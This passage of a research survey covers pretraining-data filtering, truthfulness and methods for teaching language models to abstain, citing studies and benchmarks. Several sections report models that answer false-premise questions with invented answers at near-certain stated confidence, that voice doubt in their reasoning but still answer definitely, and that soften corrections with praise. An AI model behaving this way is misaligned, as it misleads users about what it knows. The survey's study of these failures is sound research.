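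Mohri and colleagues asked whether filtering would still help if computing power were no constraint. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter required at least two occurrences of common English words and kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest, the full DCLM process, kept 2.1%. They then pretrained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the data as often as needed.

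The smallest model did better with most of the filters than with none. But at 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions. To check whether the DCLM version had lost only because it was so small, the researchers enlarged it about sevenfold, to 100 million tokens, and it still lost.

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters learned to handle random strings of letters, and most did better when documents with shuffled words were added. They suggest that a large model can process junk separately from good text, and that even shuffled documents show which words tend to appear together. This fits the earlier finding that junk takes up less of a model's capacity for facts when training lasts longer.

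In further experiments, they varied the sample from 670 million to 10 billion tokens and used models with up to 7 billion parameters. From these results they estimated that the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform RefinedWeb, one of the five filtered versions, which kept 13% of the tokens, at about $10^{30}$ computing operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, which a forecast they cite puts at $10^{29}$ by 2030. Their own estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest experiment and does not cover the other filters.

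Filtering still seems worthwhile for developers with less computing power, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models pretrained from scratch on 172 billion filtered tokens did better across eight tests than models trained on random samples. *FLUX* also found that unfiltered text gave worse results at its scale.

These results provide little evidence about truthfulness, because Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections. They also reported similar but noisier results on three question-answering benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't test popular misconceptions. None of the five filters was designed to remove false statements. The researchers expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital.

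They argue that such text is rare, based on a small check of Common Crawl. They searched for pages with keywords from MMLU exam questions, then asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages in each group.

| Subject | Supports | Refutes | Related only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
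| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. This is encouraging for textbook knowledge, but the researchers chose exam subjects with rare keywords, such as medical genetics, and few people spread rumours about these. A search for claims about vaccines or superstitions about broken mirrors might give a very different ratio.

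### What developers have disclosed

Most of the published detail about filters comes from open projects, which seldom list accuracy among their criteria. The Olmo 3 rules described above do not include it. Meta-rater combines scores for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025). Developers also still use older classifiers. In October 2026, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to other languages.

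Gaperon, a family of French and English models, is an exception. *Gaperon* (2025) lists "content accuracy" among its quality criteria and defines it as factual reliability and the use of credible sources. The developers trained a classifier to predict an overall quality grade, then used its scores to discard some documents and weight the rest. The classifier's F1 score of 75.11% measures how well it predicts the grades, not how well it detects false claims. Because accuracy is only one part of the grade, a well-written false page could still score highly.

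Elon Musk has announced a more ambitious plan, in which his company xAI would have its Grok model rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. He wrote on 20 June 2025 that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* adds that the rewriting would supply missing information and delete errors, and that Musk asked users of X to submit "divisive facts" for the training. Unless the rewriting relied on outside evidence, Grok could delete accurate text that contradicted its own mistakes, and the retrained model would have fewer chances to learn the right answer.

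## Unanswerable questions and calibration

Quality filters can discard admissions of ignorance, such as the forum reply about the Orvane Tower. This matters only if a model can learn from such replies when to abstain, even though they reflect gaps in their writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

Nobody can say what day the Orvane Tower became the tallest building, because the records burned. The right response to a question about that date is the same for every model, so a person can write it once and put it in any corpus.

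Every model should also give the same response to the false-premise question "Why is the Orvane Tower still the tallest building?" A helpful model would point out that the Kessel Building is taller, so "I don't know" would be a poor response.

"Where is Benedict located?" has an answer, Hubbard County, but some models have not learned it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, which guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The label "I don't know" is right for PaLM 2-S but would teach a model that knows the answer to withhold it. A label for this kind of question therefore has to be written for one model at one point in its training. Someone assembling a corpus for a new model cannot write such labels, because there is no model to test yet.

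Testing whether a model knows a fact takes a lot of computation, even when the model is finished. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions and answers. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right. By this test PaLM 2-S did not know 36% of the facts in their dataset. The classification was reliable, since even after fine-tuning the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

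### An "I don't know" token

*I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) avoids the labelling problem by using the model's own mistakes as the signal. It adds an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continues pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's most probable next token is wrong, the training target assigns some probability to the new token.

Let $g$ be the token that really comes next and $u$ the "I don't know" token. The loss for a wrong prediction is

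$$-(1-\lambda)\log p(g) - \lambda \log p(u), \qquad \lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(g)}{\max_i p(i)}\right).$$

The factor $\lambda$ grows as the right token falls further behind the model's favourite. The constant $\Pi$ caps it, and Cohen and colleagues set $\Pi$ to 0.5 so that the new token never becomes a better target than the right one. If the model's favourite is right, then $\lambda = 0$ and the loss is

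$$-\log p(g) - \log\bigl(1 - p(u)\bigr),$$

where the second term penalises needless doubt.

For example, suppose the training text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.2/0.5) = 0.3$. The training target is 70% "France" and 30% "I don't know", so the model learns both the fact and to express some doubt. Once the model gives "France" the highest probability, the target returns to 100% "France".

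Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens from The Pile, then tested it on five sets of factual questions phrased as sentences to complete. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, excluding the times it chose the new token. Recall is the share of all questions it answers correctly. The original model always answers, so its precision and recall are equal.

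| Questions | Original model | Precision with the token | Recall with the token | Precision by sampling | Recall by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 70.1% | 38.9% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 70.2% | 44.5% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |

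Training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed the original scores by at most 2.2 points, so the new loss accounts for the gain in precision. However, the last two columns show that a developer can get most of that gain without any training, by sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining unless more than half of them mean the same thing. The token's main advantages are that it needs only one answer per question and is clearly more precise on PopQA's obscure subjects.

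The method failed on the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their predictions collapsed during training, and at the worst point the larger of the two predicted no tokens correctly. Cohen and colleagues also note that the loss applies to every word, including many where several continuations would be equally good, so a wrong guess does not show ignorance. They suggest restricting the loss to words such as names.

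Popular errors are a more serious problem for truthfulness. In the earlier example of 100 documents, the model gives a misconception a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3. Its most likely answer matches the text in the 70 documents that repeat the misconception, so the loss discourages doubt there. The loss encourages doubt only in the 30 accurate documents, where $\lambda$ is about 0.29. The token should therefore do little about falsehoods a model has learned well, though it can help with facts the model has failed to learn.

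### Fine-tuning on a model's own gaps

Most attempts to teach abstention have used fine-tuning, where there is already a model to test. An early method, from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, has three steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Follow each correct answer in the training text with the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Add "I am sure" if the model was right in the first step and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
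3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The researchers then tried the method on questions that contradict common sense or mention invented things. On FalseQA, a set of false-premise questions, LLaMA-13B refused 95.9% of the questions after this training, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these tests contained only questions that a model should refuse, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

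Results were more mixed on answerable questions. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On factual questions from unfamiliar subject areas, LLaMA-13B scored higher with the method (77.3%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (64.1%), but LLaMA-7B scored lower (74.6% against 78.1%). A variant that labelled questions by how much the model's answers varied also reduced the expected calibration error.

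Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how such training works. A model cannot easily learn the individual answers to questions on which it has no knowledge to build. It can still lower its loss by learning one "blind guess" that suits all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y), s_i\bigr),$$

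where $s_i$ is the target for example $i$. Later, when a question is unfamiliar, the model falls back on this guess. In one test with Llama 2 7B, the correct options for unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training data were always B or C. The fine-tuned model then favoured B and C on new unfamiliar questions, whatever the right answer was.

Another of their experiments is relevant to choosing what goes in a corpus. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same number of "I don't know" answers. One copy was trained to give them to questions that were unfamiliar to it, and it learned to abstain more as new questions became less familiar. The other was trained to give them to questions chosen at random, and it learned to abstain at about the same rate whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

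Admissions of ignorance on the web probably fall between these two cases. People often can't answer obscure questions, and models also tend to know less about obscure subjects, so a corpus may teach a model roughly when to abstain. Human and model ignorance would match only loosely, since a forum user may not know something that hundreds of other pages explain.

Kang and colleagues found that rewards in reinforcement learning determine the blind guess in the same way. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. This is the right choice under these rewards unless the model is more than 60% likely to be right. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining between 0.2 and 0.8 and indicates the risk in the prompt, similar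 to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in benchmark questions.

### Learning new facts

The fine-tuning experiments with filtered Wikipedia text suggested that unfamiliar facts, even true ones, can make a model less truthful. Gekhman and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, so they did little harm if training stopped early. With longer training, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned:

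$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other two counts are the examples of each kind that the model has fitted.

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. On test questions for which its most probable answer was always correct before fine-tuning, the model scored only 55.8% after long training on unknown facts alone, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), later research found that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

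Long fine-tuning on correction pairs could encourage a model to guess on other questions, because many fact-checks concern obscure events and their corrections may be new to the model. Nobody has tested this on fact-checks, and Gekhman and colleagues studied only short answers from one model.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of the harm. In a training set where half the facts were unknown, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and did not fall with longer training. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions when training stopped early.

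### How current models handle questions they should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These include questions with unknown answers, false premises or answers that have changed since training, as well as matters of opinion, unclear requests and problems with missing information. An example of the last type is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

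Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them abstain on 24% fewer unanswerable questions on average. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of one open model from successive stages of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and preferences generally helped, except on questions with missing information. Later reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers made the model abstain less.

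These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the AI judge that scored them agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time. Later work reports similar results. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem has no solution but don't say so in their answers. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for robots. More reasoning again lowered abstention in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, and model size had little effect.

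*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with another wrong one. A model that knew the subject should answer the original question and abstain on the altered one. With the right option present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63.0%, with ChatGPT Astra the highest. Removing the right option raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The differences between models seem to reflect general caution more than an ability to notice that no option is right.

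Whether a model knows which facts it lacks is harder to test, because the tester must first find the gaps. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids this by asking about concepts that do not exist, and presents evidence that a model's behaviour on them predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. The length of an answer also affects how often models express uncertainty. In *UNCLE* (2025), Mistral-7B expressed uncertainty on about 14% of short questions, but the models tested typically did so for only about 1% of the points in long answers. Training on short "I don't know" replies may therefore do little to make models express uncertainty in essays and biographies.

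### False premises and false statements

A calibrated model abstains when its confidence is low, but abstaining this way does not help if the model answers false-premise questions confidently. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two halves apart, with an AUC of 0.50–0.58. Linear classifiers on the models' internal activations reached 0.69–0.73, and one that used only the words of the question reached 0.59.

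A question's wording can indicate much more about whether it is answerable on benchmarks that combine questions from different sources. On SelfAware, one of the sets R-Tuning used to test refusal, a classifier given only the words distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.87. A model trained to refuse unanswerable questions may have learned to recognize their wording.

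Telling models to check every premise did not work either. They challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier flagged, the share of justified challenges tripled. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise-checking makes models worse at general question answering.

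Errors in a question can also keep a model from using facts it has. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, found that adding factual errors to questions lowered the accuracy of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by 30 to 60 percentage points. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in seven models, including GPT-5.5. The researchers took false statements from translated exam questions in five languages, then either asked whether a statement was true or mentioned it while asking for study material or academic papers. Most of the models objected less often when not asked to check the statement.

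Overall, the models objected in 65.3% of replies to requests for material, but they typically said outright that the statement was wrong in fewer than half of those objections. Many replies also contained praise or agreement. In a study with 300 people, such mixed replies sometimes failed to correct the reader's belief. More corrections in the pretraining corpus might not help, since the models could often identify the same statements as false when asked directly.

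### The cost of refusing

A model that abstains more will also withhold some right answers. We can calculate how a model handles 100 questions with and without training to abstain, using the precision and recall figures from Cohen and colleagues and the accuracy figures from Gekhman and colleagues.

| Model and questions | Right without | Wrong without | Right with | Wrong with | Declined with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
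| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |
| PaLM 2-S, facts from Wikidata | 43.0 | 57.0 | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

On TriviaQA, the training did not reduce the number of right answers. On PopQA, Mistral gave 15 fewer right answers and about 59 fewer wrong ones. PaLM gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. As in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, whether this counts as an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, the training raises the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.26 points for Mistral on PopQA and 0.19 for PaLM. Most users would probably accept this trade-off for medical facts, but perhaps not when they want a lead they can check.

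A low rate of needless refusal can be misleading. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, about 43 percentage points more than a Gemma model and 56 more than a Llama model. Its stated confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of whether it was right. Any test of training on admissions of ignorance needs both kinds of question, because it is easy to improve either score by worsening the other.

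### Calibration after a change to the corpus

No published study seems to have changed the factual content of a pretraining corpus and then measured the model's calibration. Cohen and colleagues changed the loss instead of the text, and reported precision and recall instead of calibration error. They continued pretraining existing models, partly because their method relies on the rough calibration such models already have, and left pretraining from scratch to later work. R-Tuning improved calibration, but through fine-tuning. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) examines whether a model's stated confidence becomes less reliable when the model has already seen the questions used to calibrate it, but that exposure also came from fine-tuning.

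Higuchi and colleagues came closest by measuring calibration error in their study of tags, but the strings in their training data contain no claims about the world.

A direct experiment would pretrain several models on copies of the same corpus, with the admissions of ignorance removed from one copy and more added to another. Researchers would then compare each model's confidence with its accuracy, separately for facts that appear once, a few times and often. They would also need to include popular misconceptions, and to repeat the comparison after giving every model the same post-training, which can change calibration.
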